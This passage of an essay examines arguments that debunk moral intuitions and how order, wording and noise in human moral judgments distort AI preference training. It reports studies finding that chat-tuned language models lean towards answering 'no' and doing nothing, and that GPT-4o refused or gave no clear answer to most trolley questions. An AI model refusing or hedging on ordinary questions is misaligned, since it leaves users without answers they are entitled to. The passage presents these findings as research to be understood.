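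This might explain why people believe in rights, but a person can give a bad explanation of a true belief. Greene later added that people who approve of a sacrifice can always say why, while people whose answers fit the Doctrine of Double Effect often cannot. But his own example of a judgment that people cannot explain is telling men's faces from women's, which children do reliably.

### A moral premise and what it supports

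In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) rejects the simplest versions of the selective argument. Emotions may be one way of noticing what matters, so showing that emotion drives refusals isn't enough to discredit them. We also can't call a quick reaction an unreliable shortcut in ethics unless we already know the right answers. Appealing to evolution doesn't favour one theory over another either, since evolution presumably also shaped our capacity to weigh outcomes.

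Berker thinks the best version of the argument is that refusals respond to whether a harm is "up close and personal", and that this is morally irrelevant. But that argument depends on the moral premise about relevance, and would be just as strong without any reference to emotion or the brain. He also doubts that closeness explains the refusals. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant revolving tray in a trolley's path, and you can save them only by pushing the tray round, which will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push it, although you would be killing someone at close quarters.

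In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) agrees that he needs a moral premise but denies that this makes the science irrelevant. Research suggests that a defendant's race affects what juries decide in capital cases. To conclude that some of their decisions are unfair, we must add the premise that race should not affect them. Everybody accepts that premise, but we still learn something new from the research.

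Greene's evidence from trolley cases is an experiment that compared four ways of using the man on the footbridge to stop the trolley. When the agent pushed him by hand, 31% of people approved, and 33% approved when the agent used a pole. Approval was 59% when a switch beside the man dropped him through a trapdoor, and 63% when the switch was further away. Greene calls the difference personal force, meaning roughly that the agent's own muscles push the victim. Hardly anyone thinks that muscle power makes a killing worse, so he concludes that an irrelevant factor strongly influences these verdicts.

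Greene is right that such evidence matters, since nobody could have known from reflection alone that a switch would double approval. But it does not show which verdicts to correct. If personal force is irrelevant, pushing the man by hand and dropping him by remote control have the same right answer. At least 32% of people would judge the two cases differently, so at least 16% of the verdicts are wrong. The share of wrong verdicts is 47% if both acts are wrong and 53% if both are permissible, which gives almost no reason to prefer either theory.

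Greene blames the refusals because a consequentialist counts deaths, and the number of deaths is the same in all four versions. Consequentialist reasoning therefore cannot produce the difference. This is a plausible account of where the variation comes from. But it could still be wrong to use a man's body as a brake by any method, and people might feel this strongly only when they imagine using their own hands. The reaction to the push would then be correct, and the weaker reaction to the trapdoor would be the mistake. Greene acknowledges that deontological thinking might be generally right and our intuitions an imperfect version of it.

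He has two further arguments. One is that even a general loss of trust in intuitions helps consequentialists, because the main objection to their theory is that it has counterintuitive implications, whereas deontologists build their theories to fit intuitions. In the example with four intuitions, a general loss of trust did narrow the lead. Such a loss helps whichever theory has more intuitions against it, but only by weakening the objections to that theory, which gives no positive reason to accept it.

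The other argument, from Greene (2015) in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares the mind to a camera. Automatic settings work well for ordinary pictures, but a photographer trying something new should use manual mode. Similarly, Greene argues that it would take a "cognitive miracle" for quick moral reactions to handle problems that evolution, culture and personal experience have not prepared us for. He concludes that moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism.

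The camera argument fits climate change or global poverty better than it fits Footbridge. Singer explains the reaction against pushing by saying that violence at close quarters has been familiar for a very long time, while killing by switch is new. If familiarity makes intuitions trustworthy, the reaction to the push should be more reliable than the reaction to the switch. Greene could reply that a shove that saves five lives is unfamiliar even though shoving is not. But then we need to know which features of a case have to be familiar, because that determines which intuitions we can trust.

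Peter Railton thinks our quick reactions are better trained than this, because they draw on a lifetime of experience that we cannot put into words. In a later reply, Greene agrees at least that philosophers need to understand how moral intuition works.

### Whether the three influences point the same way

The experiments do not show that irrelevant influences affect refusals to sacrifice most and in predictable directions. We might expect that pattern if those refusals were the untrustworthy verdicts.

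| Influence | What would favour the selective argument | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The verdict on Footbridge shifts more than the verdict on Switch | The verdict on Switch usually shifts more |
| Time pressure | Hurried people refuse clearly more often | Little or no difference on average |
| Incidental disgust | Disgusted people refuse clearly more often | Small experiments disagree, and a larger one did not make people disgusted |

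Of the three effects, order is the biggest problem for Singer and Greene, because the judgment that changes with order is the one a consequentialist welcomes. Klenk (2021) notes in *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments* that order effects "do not obviously fit" the dual-process model.

A defender could answer, correctly, that a false judgment can be very stable. They could also say that reading about the push causes a misplaced alarm that distorts the verdict on Switch. This is doubtful, because approval of Switch does not fall after people read other upsetting stories or a version of the push that saves nobody. The disapproving verdict on Footbridge can change too, since ethicists accepted the push more often after seeing it among six options.

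The order effect doesn't count much against consequentialism either. Most deontologists also approve of turning the trolley, and a consequentialist can derive that verdict from the theory without any intuition about the case. The effect poses the biggest problem for views that require different verdicts on Switch and Footbridge, such as the Doctrine of Double Effect. In Wiegmann and Waldmann's online experiment, average approval of the two acts differed by about 2.0 points on a six-point scale when Switch came first and by 1.1 when Footbridge did. Presenting Footbridge first therefore nearly halved the contrast that the doctrine is meant to explain.

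The evidence on time has changed most since 2005. Singer relied on a finding that people who approved of the push took longer to answer, which he read as reasoning overcoming a first emotional response. Berker cites a reanalysis of the same data that went against the prediction. Later studies found that deadlines make very little difference to what people decide, and that most people who approve after thinking had already approved in their first, hurried answer. Singer's account may be right about a few of them.

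Klenk still concludes from 53 articles that controlled thinking drives approvals. But the review gives average effects for 36 factors that significantly influenced judgments, so it is a poor guide to how often attempts to influence judgments fail. The larger analyses of 2024 and 2025 are better evidence because they measured the effect of deliberation more directly.

The remaining evidence comes from patients with brain damage, whose greater willingness to approve does suggest that emotion contributes to refusals. But Berker points out that many of these patients also make disastrous decisions in their own lives, so they are odd models for improving moral judgment.

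People with psychopathic traits also approve more often of causing harm for a better outcome. Conway and Kahane, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, discuss why this does not make them utilitarians. When experimenters include cases where the harm does not bring about the better outcome, they find that people with these traits care less about both outcomes and harming, and approve because they are less reluctant to harm.

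Even if approving of pushing did take effort, we would still need a separate reason to think the intuition against pushing is bad, because effort can overcome a good intuition as easily as a bad one. Kahane observes that a selfish person may also need effort to walk away from a train wreck and suppress the urge to help.

### Why narrow targets are easier

Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, explain what a debunking argument has to establish in general. They use "debunk" to mean showing that a person holds a belief on bad grounds, which leaves open whether the belief is true. The argument needs an empirical premise, that some process is the main basis of the belief, and a moral premise, that the same process is a poor guide to right and wrong.

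Arguments against large classes of moral belief usually fail one of these requirements. Everyone agrees that word order and bad smells are irrelevant to ethics, but they change too few verdicts to be the main basis of most moral beliefs. Emotion and evolution shape many moral beliefs, but there is no agreement that they mislead us. For example, evolution may have made us care about fairness and suffering because caring helped groups to cooperate, and on most moral theories both do matter.

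Kumar and May support their view of framing with Demaree-Cotton's optimistic figure of 80%, but they allow an exception for unconfident judgments about tricky dilemmas. This exception matters more here than they suggest, because philosophers use such dilemmas to choose between theories. Kumar and May know of no experiment in which framing changed whether people condemn someone for poisoning a co-worker, but consequentialists and deontologists agree about that case.

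Kumar and May recommend a more modest argument, which targets a pair of beliefs. If people judge two similar cases differently, and the main reason is a difference they would agree is irrelevant, they are not justified in keeping both judgments. One study of parole hearings found that judges granted parole to about 65% of applicants just after a meal and to almost none just before the next. Kumar and May argue that well-fed judges might be too lenient, rather than hungry judges too harsh, as many commentators concluded. They add that one study would not be enough to settle even whether hunger was the cause.

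When people are much surer of one judgment than the other, the argument can support a definite conclusion. Singer argued in 1972 that if you must save a child drowning in front of you, you must also help starving children abroad. An experiment by Jay Musen suggests that people treat such cases differently merely because of distance. If this is right, and if distance is morally irrelevant, most people would sooner accept a duty to the distant children than give up the duty to the drowning child. Consequentialists have long defended the same conclusion, but a deontologist who believes in a duty to rescue can accept it too.

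The difference between two cases must also be described accurately before it is judged irrelevant. Kumar and May give the example of people who support affirmative action for black applicants but not for white ones. Skin colour sounds like an irrelevant reason for this, but a history of discrimination does not. Distance may similarly stand in for another factor, such as whether anyone else can help.

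The same test applies to the Doctrine of Double Effect. If personal force alone explained why people judge Footbridge and Switch differently, the pair would give the doctrine no support. But more than a third of people still objected when a distant switch dropped the man, and Greene reports that people also respond to whether a death is a means or a side effect. He plans to explain that response away as a by-product of how the brain represents actions. Until such an explanation succeeds, the effect of personal force weakens the doctrine's support but does not eliminate it.

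### Disgust and norms of purity

Disgust looks like a promising basis for a narrow argument against condemning harmless acts as impure. Many societies condemn some sexual acts, foods and ways of treating the dead on these grounds. The philosopher Daniel Kelly argues that disgust evolved to protect people from infection and follows a rule of "better safe than sorry". That rule makes sense for food, since it is worth avoiding ten harmless meals to escape one poisonous one, but it is a poor guide to moral judgement because it would have people condemn ten innocent acts to catch one wrong one.

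Experiments with foul smells and bitter drinks test whether disgust from an unrelated source affects moral judgment, and for the most part it does not. They cannot show whether people condemn an act because the act itself disgusts them. A smelly room might not change a person's judgment of incest, even if they condemn incest only because it disgusts them. Greene called the early hypnosis and dirty-desk experiments "more powerful and direct evidence" that emotion drives people to condemn harmless acts. Larger experiments have since found that unrelated disgust has little or no effect on moral judgment, so his theory has lost most of that support.

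To discredit a purity norm, researchers would have to change people's disgust at the act itself. They might give some participants a drug that reduces nausea and see whether the act stops seeming wrong. Rating the act slightly less wrong would not be enough, since the claim is that disgust is the main basis of the belief. Researchers would also have to check that participants believe the act is harmless. In a well-known story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception and are glad they did. Most readers call it wrong even when they run out of reasons. But Kumar and May cite evidence that most people do not believe such an act is harmless, and Railton suggests that they are responding to a real risk that the couple escaped by luck.

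The moral premise is harder to establish, because defenders of purity norms may regard disgust as a way of perceiving that an act is degrading, and simply denying this will not persuade them. Greene offers a better argument, about a half-brother and half-sister who fell in love as adults. If the aversion to incest exists because inbreeding causes genetic disease, and this couple cannot have children, that reason does not apply to them. He admits there could be another justification for condemning them. Researchers could also look for pairs of acts that break the same rule, and test whether people condemn only the more disgusting one. People who did would have to revise one of the two judgments by their own standards.

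Even if the argument against disgust-based intuitions succeeded completely, it would do little damage to deontology. Kant held that incest and masturbation violate the moral law, but a deontologist who starts from rights and consent need not agree. Greene himself says it is not obvious that deontologists are more likely than consequentialists to condemn someone for eating the family dog.

### The intuitions behind consequentialism

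Singer expects the objection that consequentialists also rely on intuitions, such as the intuition that five deaths are worse than one. He replies that this is a rational intuition, closer to an axiom than to a gut reaction, and that it does not seem to come from our evolutionary past. He thinks evolution gave us concern for relatives and allies but no general love of mankind, which Berker finds hard to believe.

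The intuition about five deaths is probably very secure, but it does not favour one theory over another because, as Greene points out, everyone agrees that better consequences are better if all else is equal. The controversial part of consequentialism is the claim that nothing else matters in the end. Someone who defends that claim must also believe, for example, that it makes no difference whether benefiting some people means that someone else dies. Berker notes that a deontologist can say this overlooks the relevant fact that people are separate individuals. Consequentialists know exactly what they are counting, but this doesn't show that they are counting everything that matters.

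None of the experiments on order, deadlines or disgust described so far tests these more abstract beliefs, so nobody can claim that they withstand the tests applied to the verdict on Footbridge. Researchers have tested judgments about outcomes, and in the disease problem philosophers' choices between two programmes depended heavily on whether the question mentioned deaths or lives saved. Both programmes save the same number of people on average, so the philosophers could not choose between them by counting lives.

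A consequentialist can reply that these are mistakes in applying the theory, which anyone can correct once they notice that the two descriptions match. That is fair, but a deontologist can correct inconsistent verdicts on trolley cases in the same way.

Trolley cases also test only the part of utilitarianism that permits harming some people for the benefit of others. Utilitarians usually also hold that we should make large personal sacrifices to help distant strangers. Kahane reports that different psychological processes seem to drive judgments about such sacrifices, and that someone's willingness to push a man off a bridge is little or no guide to their willingness to give up their own income. A fair comparison of the theories would have to test whether order, haste and disgust change people's views about giving as well as killing.

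## What unstable judgments do to a system trained on them

A philosopher who suspects that something irrelevant produced an intuition can leave it out of the argument, but a developer who trains an AI system on thousands of choices can rarely do the same, because the data don't record what influenced each choice. The harm depends on whether irrelevant influences push people in different directions and largely cancel out, or push everyone the same way.

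### Random flips and a constant push

The usual formula for turning annotators' choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The difference in scores therefore equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. If people choose A 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference is about 0.4. The formula allows for some inconsistency, because a person whose scores always differed by 0.4 would still choose B four times in ten.

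Now suppose that 70% of choices would favour A, but people reverse 15% of their choices at random, for instance by misreading which option is which. A then gets 85% of the choices meant for A and 15% of those meant for B, so its observed share is 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30, or 64%. A still ranks above B, but establishing this takes about twice as many comparisons as it would without the reversals. A developer who collects enough comparisons will get the ranking right.

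A constant bias is more dangerous. Suppose A scores 0.4 higher than B, so that 60% of choices would favour A, but the way the question presents the options always lowers A's score by 0.6 relative to B's. A then scores 0.2 lower than B, and only 45% of choices favour it. The chance that most choices favour A is about 16% with 101 comparisons and below 0.1% with 1,001, so more data only makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking. The developer can't detect the problem from the choices alone, because people who really preferred B by 0.2 would produce the same data.

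| True preference for A | Score difference | Observed with 15% random flips | Observed with a constant push of −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 35% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 57% | 45% |
| 70% | 0.8 | 64% | 56% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 78% | 83% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 84% | 98% |

The push reverses only close preferences, those below about 65%. Random flips reverse none, but they weaken strong preferences the most. A difference of 4.6 shrinks to 1.7, while one of 0.85 shrinks only to 0.58. This can produce the wrong answer when a system adds scores together. If a response contains one serious wrong that lowers its score by 4.6 points and four small improvements that each raise it by 0.85, its true total is −1.2. The shrunken scores add up to +0.6, and more data would not correct the mistake. Random noise therefore does little harm when people have compared two options directly, but it does more when a system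 has to weigh one serious consideration against several minor ones.

A push of 0.6 is realistic for some influences that psychologists have studied. If we treat a yes-or-no verdict as a choice between acting and not acting, the order of the cases shifted the Italian law students' verdicts on Switch by about 1.5, and wording shifted philosophers' choices in the disease problem by about 2.1. The average effects of time pressure and incidental disgust are only 0.1 or 0.2, even before any correction for publication bias. Order and wording are therefore a much greater danger to training data than time pressure and disgust.

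Comparisons also protect against some influences that would distort ratings. If a bad smell makes an annotator judge everything more harshly, it lowers both options' scores equally, so the annotator still makes the same choice. The smell can change the choice only if it affects the judgment of one option more than the other. A system trained on verdicts about single acts would learn from the harsher judgments.

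### The same kidney patients on different days

In the kidney study by Keswani, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, participants judged 60 pairs of imaginary patients in each of up to five sessions, held about two days apart. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the years of life a patient would gain, their number of dependent children and their past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The results come from the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

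On the repeated pairs, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who does so 20% of the time and is asked twice will give different answers about 32% of the time. The 14% reversal rate in the trolley retest corresponds to a departure rate of about 8%, near the low end of this range.

These changes were spread unevenly, unlike random flips. People changed their answers least on the two pairs in which seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They changed them more often on pairs they found difficult and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to respond. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. But the link with difficulty does not show that anyone's values changed, because under the Bradley–Terry model a person with fixed scores would also change their answer more often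 when two options have similar scores.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had already found a similar contrast in smaller samples. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked them to complete ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time on controversial pairs, but less than 1% of the time on average on the uncontroversial pairs in the second study. That study also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they changed it in fewer than 2% of trials, so accidental choices probably explain few of the inconsistent answers.

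In the second study, the choices for one pair of patients split 53% to 47%. If every participant had been nearly indifferent, each would have given their more frequent answer only about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 86%. So most of the split came from people with fairly settled views who disagreed with each other. A reward model trained on their pooled choices would give the two patients almost equal scores, although few of these people were indifferent.

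To look for deeper changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two models' predictions for new pairs matched, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then compared the 147 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively stable with the 153 for whom both were unstable. The stable group relied more and more on the features they considered most important, while the unstable group kept changing how much weight they gave to different features.

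The unstable group's choices were harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate neural network for each person, the error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. The gap was 5 points when they trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together, but GPT-2 made more errors for both groups. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because if someone departs from their usual answer at random a fifth of the time, no system can predict more than 80% of their answers, even if it has learned exactly what they value.

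The growth of error over time is more worrying. The researchers trained a network on a single session and tested it on later ones. For the unstable group, the error rate rose with the number of comparisons since training, and the rise was significant for three of the four sessions they tried. Changing values or growing boredom with the task would cause such a rise, but noise at a constant rate would not.

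Neither kidney study manipulated order, time pressure or disgust. Participants set their own pace, so we can learn little from their slower answers about the effect of a deadline. When the researchers repeated a pair, they also shuffled the features and swapped the patients from left to right. This was good practice, but a consistent bias towards the patient on the left would then appear as instability in the results. The researchers measured how much people's answers vary, but not how far a fixed presentation would push them all in one direction.

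### How wording changes a language model's verdict

Testing a trained language model for a consistent bias is easier, because an experimenter can ask it the same question thousands of times in different forms. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, did this with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and compared the answers with people's. They found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change if the question was reversed.

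404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a dilemma in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Anyone who answers no to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call instead of helping?" has contradicted themselves. In everyday dilemmas of this kind, the gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for four models.

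The models also favoured doing nothing. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it did not.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a further experiment that compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases. The version Meta fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without fine-tuning showed neither, and neither did Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training therefore seems to have introduced the biases, at least in this family of models.

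Annotators may have rewarded cautious answers, and training may have turned that preference into a habit of saying no. This is speculative, but it would explain why nobody corrected the problem during training, since an annotator who sees one cautious answer at a time never sees that the answers contradict each other. Annotators are unlikely to have passed on a yes–no bias of their own, because people barely show one.

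Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas over 1.35 million trials. Huang wanted to know whether a model that leans towards "no" is responding to the word itself, its position after "yes", or the verdict it expresses. To separate these, the study asked about both approval and opposition, swapped the order of the answers, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

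The results differed greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without its reasoning mode, scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both of two opposite questions. The word "no" itself accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08, so an ordinary test would have found almost no bias. But with neutral labels, it tended strongly (+0.42) to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving of an act or opposing it.

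Huang also fitted a formula that has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model with a constant push:

P = 1/(1 + e^−((θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's position on a dilemma, which Huang estimated from numerical ratings, *m* is the push from the way the question is put, and *s* measures how gradually the answer changes as θ passes from one side to the other. The push has the most effect when θ is close to zero. In line with this, Huang found that models answered consistently when they clearly favoured one side of a dilemma, but inconsistently when the dilemma was close.

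A test of clear cases can therefore miss a large bias. Gemini 3 Flash showed little bias on average, partly because its preference was nearly even in only three of the dilemmas. The fitted formula still estimated a push of −1.2 against the word "yes", which would turn a 60% preference into 31%. These estimates are rough because each rests on at most 18 dilemmas.

Results are similar for everyday cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models decide who was at fault in 2,939 stories from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The table shows how often each change altered the verdict.

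| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same question again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial edit, such as different weather | 7.5% |
| A different narrative point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |

The trivial edits made no more difference than asking the model again. The other two changes clearly made more, and verdicts changed most often in stories where the model had originally blamed nobody or everybody. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not give the rewritten stories to people. Point of view might affect people too, since they are less likely to approve of turning the trolley when the person at the switch is "you".

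Some apparent framing effects arise largely because a model answers one wording of a question more often than another. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested four OpenAI models on Switch and Footbridge. GPT-4o's answer to "Should I pull the lever?" was yes in 14% of trials, compared with 99% when the question was whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. But 69% of its responses to the first wording were refusals or gave no clear answer. Most of the increase came from trials in which it now answered, so this is weak evidence of a changed moral verdict. Approval under the first wording had also fallen from 30% nine days earlier, possibly because OpenAI had changed its safety filters.

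In Footbridge, the same change of wording raised GPT-4o-mini's approval of the push from 7% to 92%. An act can be permissible without being what you should do, so a philosopher would distinguish the two questions, which Himmelreich treats as equivalent. GPT-4o-mini may also just tend to answer "yes". In Switch, it did so even when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" and "no" meant.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices could also depend on changes that do not affect meaning, such as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier studies' claims about the moral judgments of language models do not hold up, because the studies had not separated a preference for an act from a preference for a label or position.

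It is less clear whether models are more sensitive than people. Cheung and colleagues found that models were more sensitive to yes–no wording. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), presentation order strongly affected the answers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o but had no significant effect on those of about 600 people. But *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes the general question as unsettled, and people's judgments of Switch do depend on order.

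Huang and Himmelreich also tested a different kind of order effect. They changed the order of the answers within a question and sent each question as a separate request, so their results cannot show whether a model's judgments of Switch, like people's, would be harsher after Footbridge appears in the same conversation.

### Hurry and disgust in language models

Many language models can either answer immediately or reason first, which is loosely comparable to varying time pressure. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models in both modes. Reasoning changed 1% to 9% of each model's verdicts. This is hardly more than chance variation, since a model sometimes gave different verdicts when Madur repeated a question.

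The result resembles the small average effect of deadlines on people, but some of the models generated very little reasoning even when allowed to reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1% of its verdicts and generated an average of 33 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one). Qwen3.5 changed 9% and generated an average of 2,639 tokens.

Reasoning may do more to reduce the effects of wording than to change verdicts overall. In Huang's experiment, substantial reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes–no score 0.70 closer to zero. Philosophers who reflected before judging the trolley cases showed no comparable improvement, though order effects may respond to thought differently from yes–no effects. The benefit was also uneven. GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm fell only from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest level of reasoning Huang tested. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models designed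 to reason still changed 19% of their verdicts when the researchers rearranged the instructions.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) report the experiment most similar to those on disgust. They added emotions to descriptions of contested acts, producing sentences such as "Feeling sadness, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet." Seven models then rated how acceptable each act was on a seven-point scale. Positive emotions raised the ratings of Qwen-3-8B, a small model, by an average of 1.21 points, and negative ones, including disgust, lowered them by 1.15. The shifts for GPT-5.1, a much more capable model, were only 0.12 and 0.24.

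A second set of cases paired reasonable claims with unreasonable ones, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your birthday and expecting him to pay because you cheated on him. Negative emotions led Llama-3.1-8B to rate the unreasonable claims higher in 20% of the groups, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1.

Saim and Jiang regard these shifts as a failure to match human judgment, but they varied the emotion of the person acting, whereas the experiments with foul smells varied the emotion of the person judging. How someone feels about what they are doing can be morally relevant. Remorse, for example, raised the ratings, perhaps because it suggests that the person recognises a wrong. The comparison with people is also weak, because there were only four raters, and their average ratings rose slightly with both positive and negative emotions. The experiment suggests that small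 models react crudely to emotional words, but it is not good evidence that an irrelevant feeling distorts their judgments.

### When one model labels data for another

These studies show that presentation affects language models' moral answers, but not that the models learned this from unstable human judgments. To test whether they did, researchers could train two copies of a model on judgments of the same cases, one with judgments from people who saw Footbridge first and the other with judgments from people who saw Switch first. If the copies then disagreed about Switch, the order effect would have passed from the annotators to the model. None of these studies included such an experiment.

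A model's own biases can reach another system more directly, because developers also use language models as annotators. Different people's errors partly cancel out, but if one model supplies a million annotations and tends to favour the option listed first, the same tendency applies to all of them. A fixed correction might not remove this bias, because Huang found that the same model could favour the first option under one set of labels and the last under another.

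## How to collect and correct moral judgments for machine learning

Developers can deal with irrelevant influences on people's moral judgments by changing how they ask for them or by correcting the answers during training. The available methods remove some errors well, but none of them determines which of a person's conflicting answers a system should learn.

### Balancing the order and repeating questions

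The easiest remedy is to randomise the order of the questions, so that half the annotators judge Switch before Footbridge and half judge it afterwards. The academics Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested gave Switch an average badness rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, with 4 as neutral. A system trained only on the first set of answers would learn that turning the boxcar is mildly good, and a system trained only on the second would learn that it is mildly bad. With the order randomised, the system would learn a rating of about 3.7. This rating may not be anyone's considered view, and although it no longer depends on one arbitrary order, it does depend on the mix of orders. If three quarters of the annotators had judged Switch first, it would be about 3.45.

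Averaging over orders gives the right ranking only if the errors roughly cancel. In the earlier example, 60% of choices would favour option A without any bias, a score difference of 0.4. If one order raises the difference by 0.6 and the other lowers it by 0.6, the two groups choose A 73% and 45% of the time, and the average of 59% is almost right. Left and right positions on a screen may well work like this. If instead one order has no effect and the other lowers the difference by 1.5, about the size of the order effect among the Italian law students, the groups choose A 60% and 25% of the time, and the average of 42% wrongly ranks A lower. Developers should at least record which order each annotator saw, so that they can measure the effect and train a system to predict the answers for either order, though they would still have to choose which prediction to use.

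Asking the same question several times reduces random error. If someone reverses 15% of their answers at random, taking the majority of three answers cuts the error rate to about 6%. Repetition does not correct for order effects if the Footbridge dilemma comes first every time, because the order then influences all three answers in the same way.

Repeating a question can also show that a person's answers differ without showing which to keep. Some people in the kidney retest by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or working out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Repetition can even change the judgment being measured. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio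 and Effron (2023) followed 607 American adults and found that they judged wrongdoing less unethical when they had read about it repeatedly.

To save time, some developers use active learning, choosing each new question based on a person's earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated people. Active learning still worked when instability or noise was small. When preferences changed drastically and the cases had many features, it did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because outdated answers still influenced which questions came next.

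### Reflection and a second look

Showing annotators their own conflicting judgments works better than asking them to reflect, which did not detectably shrink order effects among philosophers. In the largest experiment in *Fallible but improvable*, reviewing both cases on one screen cut people's inconsistency by 38% on average, compared with 23% on separate screens. A third group, who also saw their original answers and had to say whether they were consistent, cut their inconsistency by 48%, although the extra improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Across all three groups, people left 30% of the inconsistent pairs exactly as inconsistent as before, including some they had said were inconsistent.

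Consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone who rated two equivalent acts 2 and 5 can fix the inconsistency by choosing 2, 5 or any other single rating for both, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer one of these.

*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 814 and 1,623 people in the UK, who were more likely to recognise inconsistency in somebody else's moral judgments than in their own. A London School of Economics announcement, *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), reports that the researchers recommend asking others to scrutinise our moral views. Developers could follow this advice by having annotators review each other's answers, preferably pairing those who saw the cases in different orders, because two people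 who both saw Footbridge before Switch might simply confirm each other's verdict.

### Training that allows for wrong answers

A different approach is to accept that some answers are wrong and correct for them in training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model. The training penalises the model for favouring responses that annotators rejected. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the penalty to allow for random reversals. If annotators reverse a known share ε of their choices, and L is the ordinary penalty, the new one is

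[(1 − ε) × L(choice as recorded) − ε × L(choice reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the penalty the model would have received if nobody had reversed a choice. The same correction works on percentages, where the true share is (observed share − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In the earlier example, 15% random flips turned a 70% preference for A into 64%. The correction gives (0.64 − 0.15)/0.70 = 0.70, the original share.

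The correction needs more data as the flip rate rises. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, and notes that at 50% the correction's denominator is zero and a model can learn nothing. Developers rarely know the rate, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data held back from training.

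This method can make a constant bias worse. In the earlier example, a push of −0.6 turned a 60% preference for A into 45%. If a developer mistakes this bias for random noise and applies the 15% correction, the estimate falls to 43%, further from the true 60%. Random flips pull every share towards 50%, so the correction moves every share away from it, including any that bias has moved to the wrong side.

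Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object that a single flip rate is unrealistic because some comparisons are harder than others. Their method estimates a separate rate for each comparison from the length of the responses, how predictable the text is, and how clearly the model prefers one response. If the estimated rate is above 50%, training can favour the response the annotator rejected. This makes sense if tired people misread long answers. But the researchers had to decide beforehand which features might indicate error. A developer who added question order to the list would already be assuming that order causes errors. The method also gives no weight to a comparison with an estimated rate of 50%, so it might discard a moral question that is close because there are good reasons on both sides.

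*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that most methods for fixed datasets guard against random noise, and proposes protection against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, up to some limit. This protection suits moral data better, because question order can also push many labels in one direction. It cannot recover missing information, though. If 45% of the recorded choices favour A and up to 15% of the labels might be wrong in either direction, the true share could be from 30% to 60%, so the data do not show which option most people prefer.

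### The form of the question

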